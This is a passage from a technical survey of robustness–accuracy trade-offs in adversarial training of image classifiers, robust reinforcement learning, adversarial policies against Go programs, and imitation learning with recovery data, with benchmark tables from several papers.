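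The weight w, which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ, sets the balance. These are their 2019 results for a small network on CIFAR-10, with ε at 0.031 and a 20-step attack:

| Weight w | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Robust accuracy rises by about 4.2 points for each point of clean accuracy lost between the first two rows, but by only about 1.1 points between the last two. The trade-off was much more favorable on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where raising w from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by 0.25 points and raised robust accuracy at ε = 0.1 by 4.6 points.

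Changing w moves a network along the frontier that this training method can reach. A better method, more data or a larger network might reach a better frontier, unless the data distribution makes that impossible. Zhang and colleagues give an example where it does, a line divided into strips of width ε with alternating labels. The perfect classifier makes no errors on clean inputs, but an attacker can always move a point into a neighbouring strip. A classifier that gives the same answer everywhere is right half the time, with or without an attack, and no classifier has higher robust accuracy.

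### Are real images far enough apart?

Yang and colleagues tested whether real images resemble those strips. For each training image, they found the nearest image with a different label, measuring distance as the largest difference in any colour value. An attacker can make two images identical only if they are within 2ε of each other, by moving each one halfway. On CIFAR-10, the closest pair was 0.212 apart, well above the 2ε limit of 0.062. MNIST and a subset of ImageNet had larger margins relative to their limits. SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, had a smaller margin, with the closest pair 0.094 apart and a limit of 0.062. The results for SVHN and the ImageNet subset exclude a few duplicates and very noisy images.

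If all images from different classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier has both perfect clean accuracy and perfect robustness to changes smaller than r. One such classifier assigns each image to the class with the nearest possible member. This works because a change smaller than r leaves the image less than r from its own class and more than r from every other.

But building this classifier requires knowing every image that could belong to each class, including those nobody has collected, and distances within a sample reveal little about the uncollected ones. A sample from the problem that Tsipras and colleagues constructed would pass the same test. Among 50,000 random points with 10,000 weak features, any two would almost certainly differ by more than 3 in at least one feature, far more than the 0.12 the test requires. The trade-off in that problem is still unavoidable because the underlying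 distributions overlap. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't establish perfect accuracy on the full distribution, but they expect very similar images from different classes to be too rare to matter on these test sets.

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) argue more directly, in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, that an accurate and robust classifier already exists, because people recognise photographs despite such small changes. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated this objection, noting that networks outscore people on some benchmarks, possibly by using fragile features that people ignore. If so, human vision shows that good robust accuracy is possible, but not that it's compatible with the highest clean scores.

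### Too little data or too simple a model

Raghunathan and colleagues attribute the loss in ordinary accuracy to limited data. They show that training on altered examples can increase error on unaltered ones, even when every altered example has the correct label and a perfect robust model exists.

Suppose the true rule multiplies one feature by 4 and ignores another, and the ordinary training data contain no information about either. A common fitting procedure uses the smallest weights consistent with the data, so it gives both features a weight of 0. Training on an altered example then adds the constraint that the two weights sum to 4. The smallest weights that fit are now 2 and 2, which is closer to the truth for the first feature but further from it for the second. If the features have variances of 1 and 10 in ordinary use, the average squared error on clean inputs rises from 16 to 44.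 One more example that separates the two features would remove the error.

Results on real images differ on whether more training data reduces the loss in clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean error between adversarial and ordinary training shrank as the training set grew. Tsipras and colleagues found instead that adversarial training helped clean accuracy when there were few examples, especially on MNIST, but hurt it when there were more. Both sets of experiments were limited to the available datasets, so neither shows what would happen with unlimited data.

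Other evidence favours the data explanation. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Yang and colleagues had a robust accuracy of about 93% on its training images and 43.5% on new ones, so it could fit robust labels but didn't generalise. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, improved both clean and robust accuracy for TRADES. On SVHN, at one setting of w, clean accuracy rose from 91.85% to 94.10% and robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. With plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, dropout raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points and lowered robust accuracy by 0.4 points.

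Extra unlabelled images can also help. In robust self-training, an ordinary model labels these images, and the robust model is trained to match those labels on clean and altered versions. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that in linear regression without noise, this improves robustness without increasing clean error. On CIFAR-10, it improved both robustness and clean accuracy over plain adversarial training at every size of labelled training set, with the largest gains at the smallest size. When Yang and colleagues used a version without extra images, the large gap between training and test scores remained.

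Nakkiran (2019) proposed that adversarially trained models lose accuracy because they are too simple. A robust decision boundary may need a more complicated shape than an accurate one. Raghunathan and colleagues object that neural networks are flexible enough to memorise random labels, but Yang and colleagues' results on MNIST, an easy dataset, support Nakkiran. At ε = 0.1, the strongest TRADES setting lowered the clean accuracy of a small network from 99.20% to 97.54%. A larger network lost no clean accuracy, scoring 99.59% with TRADES and 99.51% without it, and its robust accuracy was 98.73%.

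### Two theorems from October 2026

*On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) compares the decision boundaries of the most accurate and most robust classifiers for two-class problems, allowing classifiers of any shape. The distance between the two boundaries is at most a constant times ε if the accurate boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times √ε if it has corners. Reducing ε by a factor of 100 therefore reduces the upper bound by a factor of 100 for smooth boundaries and 10 for those with corners.

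This supports Nakkiran's explanation for small perturbations. With unrestricted classifiers, robustness requires only a small shift of the boundary, which reduces accuracy only slightly because the two labels are almost equally likely there. Morris and colleagues assume that one label becomes clearly more likely with distance from the boundary. Their theorem bounds how far the boundary shifts rather than the error rate, and the constant in the bound depends on the data. The boundary can shift even with unlimited data, so the theorem doesn't rule out a loss of accuracy at any given ε.

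This result also gives the data explanation some support. To extend it to a finite sample, Morris and colleagues need roughly (1/ε)^(Cd) examples, where d is the number of features and C is between 1.5 and 3. With C = 2 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 examples for two features and 10²⁰ for ten. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. Far fewer examples may be enough in practice because photographs have a lot of structure, but the theorem gives no useful guarantee for datasets of realistic size.

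*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) identifies when adversarial training still lowers ordinary accuracy despite unlimited data. A linear transformer is a simplified version of the network behind language models. Kumano's model receives labelled examples of a new task and then classifies another input, which an attacker may have altered within an ℓ2 limit. The inputs in each class follow a normal distribution.

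The most accurate classifier weights each independent feature by its mean divided by its variance. The most robust one divides by the variance plus τ, a number that grows with how far the attacker can move the input. Suppose one feature has a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, and another has a mean of 0.2 and a variance of 0.01, so that each is equally informative on its own. The accurate weights are 2 and 20, which give 99.8% clean accuracy. But an attacker who can move the input by about 1.02 can reverse the small second feature, which reduces robust accuracy to practically zero. That limit corresponds to τ = 1, so the robust weights are 1 and about 0.2. With these weights, clean accuracy falls to 97.9% and robust accuracy rises to 84.1%.

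If both variances were 1, adversarial training would change the weights from 2 and 0.2 to 1 and 0.1. Their ratio would stay the same, so every decision would too, and clean accuracy would not fall. Kumano proved that, in general, adversarial training loses no clean accuracy if all the directions that carry information about the label have the same variance, and always loses some if at least two of them have different variances.

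The loss of ordinary accuracy remains even with unlimited tasks and examples and a network deep enough to represent the best robust classifier, so neither scarce data nor a simple model can explain every case. The theorem doesn't contradict Yang and colleagues' argument, which requires separated classes, because normal distributions overlap. Kumano also found that coming within a fixed margin of the best possible error takes one labelled example for ordinary prediction, but a number proportional to √d for robust prediction.

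In Kumano's experiments with six-layer transformers on pairs of image classes, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0% on Tiny ImageNet and from 78.0% to 74.6% on Caltech-256. Scores varied by several points between runs, and the Caltech-256 drop is within that variation.

### Benchmark results up to 2026

*Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, April 2026) compared adversarial training methods under AutoAttack. The table shows results for WideResNet-28-10, a medium-sized network, under an ℓ∞ limit (8/255 on CIFAR-10). RAAT is the paper's own method.

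| Benchmark | Plain adversarial training, clean / robust | RAAT, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.5% / 51.0% | 87.5% / 51.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.0% / 27.3% | 59.9% / 27.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 47.8% / 20.0% | 49.3% / 21.3% |

These comparisons use a small network and only the standard training images, so they understate what larger networks and more data could achieve. They also use a stronger attack than older evaluations did. Zhang and colleagues reported 56.6% robust accuracy for TRADES in 2019, using a weaker attack. When Wang and colleagues retrained TRADES, it scored 57.2% under a similar attack and 51.9% under AutoAttack.

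Better methods have brought modest gains at a fixed network size. On CIFAR-10 with the small PreActResNet-18, a leading 2020 method had 81.1% clean and 50.1% robust accuracy, and the best 2026 version of RAAT has 82.8% and 51.7%. Using a larger network made more difference. Moving plain adversarial training from the small ResNet-18 to WideResNet-28-10 raised clean accuracy by 4.6 points and robust accuracy by 4.2. Because both rose, the smaller network's scores were not a point at which raising one accuracy must lower the other.

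Part of the loss in clean accuracy also seems to bring no gain in robustness. The standard objective applies the same perturbation limit to every training image. Wang and colleagues identified images that a network classified correctly but could be made to misclassify with a perturbation a tenth of the usual size. Using weaker perturbations on only these images hardly affected robust accuracy, and a suitable strength improved clean accuracy. Weakening the perturbations on the remaining images sharply reduced robustness.

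Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, found that successful attacks on an adversarially trained network surprisingly changed its output less than unsuccessful ones did. This suggests that the decision boundary was too close to the images where the attacks succeeded. Wang and Liu therefore train the output to change in proportion to the perturbation rather than to stay constant.

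### How much of the cost is forced

On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the loss of clean accuracy appears entirely avoidable, since the larger network avoided it. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, larger networks, unlabelled images and better generalisation have each recovered some clean accuracy without reducing robustness, so at least that part of the loss came from limited resources. The loss from over-perturbing images near the boundary comes from the objective itself. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a network similar to WideResNet-28-10 scored 95.3% with ordinary training, about eight points above the 2026 result. No proof or experiment shows how much of that gap is unavoidable.

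A large enough perturbation limit would make some loss unavoidable. At ε = 0.106, or about 27/255, an attacker could turn the two closest CIFAR-10 images with different labels into the same image, and no classifier could then label both correctly. Where classes overlap, as in Kumano's problem, even the smallest perturbation can make some loss unavoidable.

Until someone closes the remaining gap, developers face the same kind of choice as between booking policies A and B. If the ordinary network scores 95.3% on clean images and 0% on attacked ones, and the robust network scores 87.5% and 51.8%, the robust network would have higher average accuracy once attackers alter more than about 13% of images.

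## Robust reinforcement learning in control and games

A robot or game-playing program makes hundreds of decisions in a row, and one bad decision changes the situation it faces next, whereas a classifier labels each image separately. The standard small example of the trade-off between performance and safety in such systems is cliff walking, from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*. An agent crosses a grid 12 squares wide and 4 high, from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right. The ten squares between those corners are a cliff. The agent loses 1 point for each step and 100 for a fall, which also sends it back to the start. The shortest path runs along the edge of the cliff and takes 13 steps. The safe path goes up to the top row first and takes 17.

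Two classic algorithms learn different paths. Both keep a table of values Q(s, a), which estimate the total future reward for taking action a in state s, and both correct one entry after every step:

Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [ r + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

SARSA: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [ r + γ × Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward for the step, s′ is the next state, γ is the discount on later rewards and α is the size of the correction. In SARSA, a′ is the action the agent takes next. In Q-learning, the maximum is the value of the best next action, whether or not the agent takes it.

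The difference matters because the agent makes 10% of its moves at random to explore. A quarter of random moves go downwards, so the agent has a 2.5% chance of falling from each square on the edge. Q-learning values an edge square as if the best move always followed, so these falls don't lower its estimate. SARSA's estimate includes the random moves, which lower it by about 2.5 points for each edge square. Over ten squares, that reduction outweighs the four extra steps of the safe path.

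In Sutton and Barto's cliff-walking experiment, SARSA scores roughly −25 per run and Q-learning −50 while the agents still make some random moves. Once the random moves stop, Q-learning's path along the cliff edge scores −13 and SARSA's safer path −17. Falls lower the edge path's score by about 250 points times the share of random moves, so it beats the safe path only if fewer than about 1.6% of moves are random.

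This trade-off is unavoidable on this map because every 13-step path runs along the edge. But the safe path sacrifices performance only if slips are abnormal. If the floor were always icy, slips would be part of normal conditions, and the safe path would have the higher clean score. Q-learning would then avoid the edge too, because its value estimates include the effects of the floor and leave out only the agent's own random choices.

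### Four ways to train against disturbances

Exploration supplies the disturbance in cliff walking. Developers of robot policies, who train mostly in simulators, have to add it themselves.

Domain randomisation varies the simulator's physics between runs. At the start of each run, the software draws values such as gravity, body proportions and motor strength from a set range and keeps them fixed throughout. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used a range of 10% either side of normal for simulated walking robots. The policy still trains on its average score, so domain randomisation widens the range of conditions that the average covers but doesn't search for the worst one.

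Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) searches for damaging disturbances by training a second policy, the adversary, to lower the robot's score. The adversary pushes the robot with a limited force, for example 5 newtons on the foot of a one-legged hopper. The two policies take turns training, each while the other is frozen, so the pushes concentrate on whatever the robot currently handles worst.

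ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries) uses the same alternation, but its adversary distorts what the policy observes. For example, it can shift a robot's reported joint angles by up to a set limit without moving the joints. Because the adversary trains on the whole run, it can learn to cause a small misstep that leads to a fall later, whereas an attack on an image classifier has to cause an error at once. A variant, ATLA-SA, gives the policy a memory of the last 100 steps, which it can use to detect consistent sensor errors.

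The fourth method has no adversary policy. It adds a penalty for behaving differently when the observation changes slightly:

loss = ordinary loss + λ × average over s of [ max over s̃ near s of D(π(s), π(s̃)) ]

π(s) is the policy's set of action probabilities in state s, s̃ is a distorted observation of that state, and D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. This is close to the second term of TRADES for image classifiers. Software can calculate an upper limit on D directly from the network's weights, so the method needs no extra runs in the simulator.

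An early comparison found little benefit from training against adversaries. *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym* (Glossop, 2022) trained policies to balance a pole on a moving cart. Without disturbances, RARL and a variant with several adversaries scored about the same as two ordinary algorithms, PPO and SAC, so robust training did not visibly reduce performance. RARL did best when random noise affected the motor, but PPO did best overall under sudden, lasting pushes. Balancing a pole is an easy task, so ordinary training may have left little for adversarial training to improve.

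### A robustness weight that adjusts itself

The penalty method depends heavily on λ, which developers usually choose by trying many values and then keep fixed. In September 2026, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, proposed adjusting it during training. They start from a bound on the gap between the clean return J(π) and the return J(π_wc) under the worst allowed distortion of observations:

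J(π) − J(π_wc) ≤ [ 2 × R_max / (1 − γ)² ] × average of D(π, π_wc)

R_max is the largest reward or penalty for a single step. D is now the total variation distance, the most that the distortion can change the probability of any set of actions. A distortion that barely changes the policy's action probabilities can't change the return much.

The bound is very loose. With γ at 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, the factor in brackets is 20,000, while the return always lies between −100 and 100. For an average change of 1% in the action probabilities, the bound is therefore 200, which is the largest gap possible. The bound supports penalising such changes but gives little guidance on how strongly to do so.

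Andam and colleagues derive similar bounds for two other methods. Radial trains on a pessimistic version of the ordinary loss, and WocaR-RL favours actions with a good worst-case return. Each bound contains the method's own term and the penalty on changed behaviour. This helps explain why adding the penalty to either method improved robustness in earlier work.

In the paper's own method, RaC (robustness as a constraint), developers set a tolerated gap, such as 20% of the current clean return. After each batch of runs, the software estimates the gap from the bound, then raises λ if the estimate exceeds the tolerance and lowers it otherwise. This applies the automatic search for a constraint's shadow price to distorted observations. A variant called RaC-Mono instead requires that the worst-case return never fall from one update to the next. The practical versions of both drop some terms of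 the bounds to keep training stable, so they can violate their constraints.

Andam and colleagues tested eight methods on three simulated robots and ran 2,328 trained attackers against each policy. The table gives the clean return, then the lowest return across three families of attack.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty, fixed λ | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
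| Penalty, adjusted λ (RaC-SA) | 4,983 / 4,802 | 2,276 / 1,074 | 5,763 / 3,866 |
| Radial | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
| Radial with penalty | 5,272 / 4,614 | 2,877 / 1,054 | 4,588 / 3,977 |
| RaC-Radial | 5,903 / 3,728 | 2,617 / 1,487 | 5,585 / 4,644 |
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
| WocaR-RL with penalty | 4,786 / 4,397 | 3,147 / 1,151 | 4,800 / 4,444 |
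| RaC-Mono | 5,335 / 4,670 | 2,782 / 1,157 | 4,434 / 1,603 |

On Walker2d, adjusting λ lowered the penalty method's clean return by 6% but raised its return under attack almost tenfold. On HalfCheetah both returns rose, so the policy trained with a fixed λ had given up clean performance without gaining robustness. On Hopper both returns fell, the clean return by more than a third.

No method had both the highest clean return and the highest attacked return on any robot. The most robust policy's clean return was 16% below the highest on HalfCheetah, 26% below on Hopper and 13% below on Walker2d. This suggests a trade-off, though all the policies used the same small network and 2 million training steps, and larger networks reduced the trade-off in image classifiers. The table also has no policy trained without any defence, so it can't show the full loss of clean return from robust training.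 The returns vary widely between runs. Andam and colleagues also picked each method's policy by its results under these same attacks, so the attacked returns are probably somewhat too high.

Developers still have to choose the tolerance. Under one family of attacks on HalfCheetah, RaC-Radial scored 888 with a tolerance of 10% and 4,680 with 20%. On Walker2d, RaC-SA scored 4,858 with 10% and 1,679 with 50%. Training RaC-SA takes about 2.5 hours, modestly more than the 2.2 hours with a fixed λ.

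### RobustRLlib and its 273 tests

Researchers test most robust methods against the disturbance each was designed for. RobustRLlib, which Chen and colleagues released in October 2026, runs 17 robust algorithms and 6 standard ones through shared tests. Some learn online, by acting in a simulator, and others offline, from a fixed set of recorded runs. In the standard protocol, Chen and colleagues train five copies of each algorithm on the normal task, freeze the policies and run each one 20 times under every disturbance. Domain randomisation and RARL add their own disturbances during training.

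The benchmark has 273 perturbation configurations, each specifying what changes, how, and by how much. The main comparison uses 220 of them, on walking, manipulation, navigation and driving tasks. Another 44 isolate disturbances to observations, actions, physics or timing, and the rest include combinations. On most tasks, a score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert or a strong reference policy.

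Robust methods scored higher on average at all four levels of disturbance, but their lead shrank from 10.3 points at the mildest level to 5.1 at the most severe. For the walking robots, the mildest level changes gravity, body shape or motor strength by 10%, and the most severe by 40%. Both groups' scores fell as the disturbances grew.

Part of the lead comes from the base algorithms. Three offline methods that train on imagined future events beat the average standard algorithm by 9.8 points, but they beat IQL, the standard algorithm they are built on, by only 2.5 points, with a margin of error that includes zero. The clearest gain came from domain randomisation and RARL, which scored 6.6 points above their base algorithms with the same number of training steps. ATLA's results are harder to interpret because it trained for about 5 million steps, while PPO, its base algorithm, trained for 2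 million.

The disturbance a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it outperformed the others. Domain randomisation performed best under changed physics, as intended, but also under delayed actions. ATLA-SA, designed for distorted observations, also performed best under disturbed actions.

Chen and colleagues tested their strongest online and offline methods under several disturbances at once, modelled on published work with real robots. For the one-legged hopper, these were altered friction, mass and motor strength, occasional pushes, noisy motors and a delay of 8 to 16 milliseconds. Both methods scored less than half of what they had scored without disturbances, and the combination lowered scores more than any single disturbance did. The delay alone reduced the hopper's score by about two-thirds, because a balancing robot falls if it is corrected too late.

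Chen and colleagues compared SPiDR with domain randomisation on a task where a simulated arm opens a drawer. Both methods used the same base algorithm, randomised physics and the same amount of experience, but SPiDR also penalised the policy for straining the arm's joints. Under physical conditions outside their training range, both methods had a success rate of about 99.6%. SPiDR kept joint strain within a set limit in 84% of runs, while domain randomisation exceeded the limit in every run. Adding safe joint use to the objective therefore improved safety in this task without reducing the success rate.

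A larger disturbance does not always reduce performance more. Chen and colleagues tested a two-armed robot policy learned from human demonstrations. It kept 95% of its normal performance under the largest change in gravity but only 33% under the strongest image blur. A change in brightness altered the same images about seven times as much as the blur did but barely affected performance.

The main comparison averages only disturbed conditions, so it doesn't show whether robust training lowers performance when there are no disturbances. The robust group's lead was largest under the mildest disturbances, so the group as a whole seems unlikely to lose much in undisturbed conditions, but individual methods still could. Glossop's four algorithms scored about equally without disturbances, though on a much easier task.

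### When noise-free training does better

Training with the same disturbance that will appear in the test doesn't always help. Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024), in *The Indoor-Training Effect*, compare this to tennis, where a player may master the strokes faster indoors than in the wind. They built 60 variants of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout. In some, they added random noise to the probabilities of what happens next, so that a ghost could occasionally make a move the rules forbid. In others, they changed how the ghosts or the opposing paddle behaved.

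For each variant, one agent was trained and tested in the altered game, while another was trained in the original game and tested in the altered one. On one Pac-Man grid, the agents trained without noise scored higher at both noise levels, with results averaged over 500 agents. This was true for both Q-learning and SARSA and for two exploration methods. Agents trained in the original game also scored higher in several variants of Pong and Breakout.

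Bono and colleagues traced the result to exploration. The agent trained without noise did as well or better when both agents had tried similar combinations of states and actions, but worse when it had missed combinations that the other agent had tried.

The agents trained with noise had not found the best policy for the noisy game after their 1,000 training games, since agents trained without noise did better in it. The ideal policies for the quiet and noisy games may still differ. Noise made learning harder, much as frequent tool failures slowed the training of language-model agents, so the loss came from training resources and method. The result also suggests training the basic skill first and adding disturbances later, although the experiment didn't test that order.

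### Superhuman Go programs with a weak spot

The board game Go shows the difference between average and worst-case strength unusually clearly. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human. Yet *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) presented a trained opponent that won 97% of its games against KataGo but lost to human amateurs. This opponent steers the game towards large ring-shaped groups of stones, whose safety KataGo misjudges. Amateurs can easily learn to handle these positions.

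KataGo learns Go by playing against itself, and its objective averages over the positions that come up in those games. Two copies of the same strong player rarely build rings of stones, so misjudging them barely affects the training objective.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that strong play and robust play in Go don't conflict in principle, because one player's gain is the other's loss. A perfect player would win every game from a winning position, however strange the opponent's moves. They tested three defences, but newly trained opponents beat all of them.

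The first defence came from KataGo's developers, who from December 2022 started at most a few tenths of a percent of training games from positions typical of the attack. The resulting program reliably beat the original attacker. But a new opponent, trained with 6% of the computation used to train KataGo, beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games by exploiting a different weakness. Another opponent won 56% of games against the May 2024 version with a variation on the old attack, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions before each move.

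For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which an attacker and KataGo took turns training against each other. The final program beat all the earlier attackers but lost 42% of its games to the last one, while again examining 65,536 positions per move. A separate attacker, trained with less than 5% as much computation as the program, won 81% of games when the program examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. Extra computation during play gives some protection, though not against every attacker.

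The third defence replaced KataGo's network with a transformer, in case the old design caused the misjudgement. An adapted attacker still won 78% of games. KataGo's developers have since moved their main training run to transformers, and in September 2026 reported that it was progressing well. The 2024 result gives little reason to expect that changing the network alone will remove the weakness.

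Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation, and they suggest that training on a large enough collection of attacks might give full protection. In their nine rounds, however, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, and the program's defences carried over poorly even between attacks that look almost the same to a person.

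They also suggest changing self-play itself, for example by training against a varied population of opponents. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test of this approach in a fighting game. Policies trained with a population were generally harder to exploit than one trained alone, but a specially trained opponent eventually beat each of them more than half the time. Human players could also beat them fairly consistently with a simple mix of defence and well-timed low kicks.

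Policies trained by self-play may also be exploitable because self-play can cycle, with each new strategy beating the last but losing to an older one. *GARIP* (2026) presents a method that keeps each new policy close to a running average of earlier ones. This made policies harder to exploit in Connect Four and Othello. In a game where self-play did not cycle, the policies from ordinary self-play were the hardest to exploit.

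## Learning from flawless demonstrations and learning from recoveries

KataGo misjudged rings of stones because such positions rarely came up in its training games. Policies that learn by imitation have a similar gap in their training data, because skilled demonstrators rarely make the mistakes a learner will. Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation, trains a network to predict which action an expert took in each recorded situation. A robot trained this way on a thousand clean grasps has no example of what to do after a missed one. *Recursive Self-Improvement of Visuomotor Policies through Local Recovery Supervision* (Zhang, 2026) describes how such a policy may continue along its usual path with an empty gripper.

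### How small errors compound

Suppose a policy has a 0.1% chance of choosing a wrong action at each step and, after its first error, gets every remaining step wrong. With error rate ε and T steps, the first error comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) and spoils T − t + 1 steps, including step t. The average loss is about 1.3 steps in a 50-step task and 4.9 in a 100-step task, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss. If the policy recovered immediately after each error, the average loss would be only 0.05 and 0.1 steps.

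Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell proved a general bound of this kind, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state as

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

J is the expected total cost of a run, π* is the expert, and each step costs between 0 and 1. ε is how often the policy departs from the expert's action in situations the expert visits, so it doesn't measure how the policy behaves in situations that only the policy's own mistakes produce. The bound is tight, meaning that in some problems the extra cost grows with the square of the task's length.

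Ross and colleagues also give a bound that grows only linearly:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε′

ε′ is the policy's error rate in the situations it reaches itself, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can undo any mistake within a few steps, u is small. If a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the advantage over the quadratic bound disappears. Like the bias span in robust control, u measures how costly it is to end up in a bad state.

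### DAgger and the learner's own mistakes

To use the linear bound, developers need a policy that makes few errors in the situations its own actions lead to. DAgger (dataset aggregation), the algorithm that Ross and colleagues introduced, collects training data from those situations. Developers first train a policy on the expert's runs. They then let the policy perform the task while the expert labels each situation with the action the expert would have taken. They add the labeled situations to the earlier data, retrain the policy on all of it, and repeat.

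In the racing game Super Tux Kart, the policy had to steer round a floating track without falling off. Training a behaviour-cloned policy on more laps by a human driver did not reduce its falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained few recoveries. With DAgger, the policy stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about one lap each.

A behaviour-cloned policy for Super Mario Bros. often got stuck against obstacles. The expert it imitated, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching them, so the demonstrations didn't show how to get free. DAgger's early policies got stuck too, but the expert then labelled those situations, and later policies learned to escape. In both games, performance stagnated as the developers added clean demonstrations, so too little data alone doesn't explain the missing ability.

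DAgger helped much less with handwriting, where the policy read a word one letter at a time and used its previous guess as part of the next input. The policy recognised 85.5% of letters with DAgger, against 83.6% with ordinary training. A wrong guess changes only a small part of the next input, so errors are unlikely to compound.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) showed that without further assumptions no algorithm can avoid quadratic growth, even if the learner can consult the expert during training. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proved that behaviour cloning can achieve linear growth if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, one shared rule covers every step, and the network can represent the expert exactly.

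Their result also requires log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the expert's action. This loss adds up over a demonstration, so a low total limits the chance that the policy departs from the expert at any point in a run. A departure can lower performance by at most T, so the growth is linear. Under these conditions, consulting the expert, as DAgger does, brings no further gain in general.

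People who demonstrate tasks for robots are unlikely to meet the first condition, because they vary their movements. Foster and colleagues show that quadratic growth can return when an expert's actions vary, but not if mistakes are easy enough to recover from.

### The arithmetic of recovery

Suppose a task takes 50 steps and any unrepaired error ruins it. A policy that errs at 2% of steps and never recovers succeeds in 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, of runs. Another policy errs at 3% of steps but repairs 80% of its errors. This leaves unrepaired errors at 0.6% of steps, so it succeeds in 0.994⁵⁰, or about 74%, of runs. Even if it erred at 10% of steps, it would do as well as the first policy, because only 2% of steps would have unrepaired errors.

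Both figures measure clean performance, since the only errors are the policy's own. Recovery therefore doubles the clean score in this example. But a developer would prefer the policy that never recovers if they compared the two by how often each chose a wrong action.

Repairs also take time. If the task had a hard limit of 50 steps and every repair took extra steps, no repaired run would finish in time. The recovering policy would then succeed only when it made no errors, which would happen in about 22% of runs (0.97⁵⁰).

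The calculation assumes that each step has the same chance of an error, and each error the same chance of repair, whatever happened before. In practice, a repair may leave the robot in an unusual position where further errors are more likely. If the first error triples the error rate to 9% for the rest of the run, the success rate falls from 74% to about 59%.

Dependence between repairs can also raise the average success rate. If repairs always work in four runs out of five and never work in the fifth, perhaps because the camera cannot see a transparent lid, success is about 84%. But retrying does not help in the runs where repairs fail. An average repair rate is not enough to predict success over a long task.

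### RaC: recover, then correct

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RaC*, built a training method for two-armed robots around recovery. They start with a policy trained on full demonstrations and let it run while a person holding virtual-reality controllers watches. When the robot seems about to fail, the person takes over and follows two rules.

- **Recover, then correct.** The operator first moves the robot back to a familiar position, one like those it passed through earlier in the demonstrations, and then completes the current sub-task.
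- **Stop after the intervention.** The run ends there. Otherwise the policy would begin later sub-tasks from situations that the person had partly created, which it might not reach by itself.

The training objective is still imitation, and only the data change. A recovery segment is often easier to learn than a correction because it needs less precision. A shirt and hanger can start in many acceptable positions, but the hanger fits into the collar in very few. A policy that can back out also gets more attempts. If each attempt at the collar independently succeeds 60% of the time, three attempts give a 94% chance of success. Hu and colleagues compare this retrying to language models that backtrack as they write.

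Recovery segments are easy to leave out because they undo progress. For example, pulling a half-inserted hanger out of a collar moves the robot further from the goal. An objective that copies only the best action would omit this step, because a skilled operator could usually push the hanger in from where it was. But the best action depends on who has to finish the task, and the policy is less skilled than the operator. If the policy would succeed 40% of the time by pushing on and 70% by starting again, it should start again, even though the operator should push on.

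Operators tend to continue with the task unless told otherwise. In a simulated task, interventions without the first rule had a 1:3 ratio of recovery frames to correction frames, which later fell to 1:10. With the rule, the ratio stayed between 1:1 and 1:2. DROID, a large and widely used collection of robot demonstrations, also contains less recovery than correction. Hu and colleagues examined a 1% sample and found recovery in 3.68% of episodes and correction in 16.58%.

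The three real tasks were hanging a shirt, sealing an airtight container and packing a burger into a takeout box. The fourth task, in simulation, was fitting a block and two sockets together. Each real task had five to seven sub-tasks, and a trial succeeded only if the robot completed them all. Hu and colleagues ran 60 trials for each real task and 100 for the simulated one.

After five hours of data collection, the robot hung the shirt in 78.3% of trials. Two earlier systems, ALOHA Unleashed and GR-3, had reached 75% with about 89 hours of demonstrations and about 64% with 116 hours, respectively. The reported tenfold reduction in data comes from this comparison, but the robots, networks and test conditions all differed.

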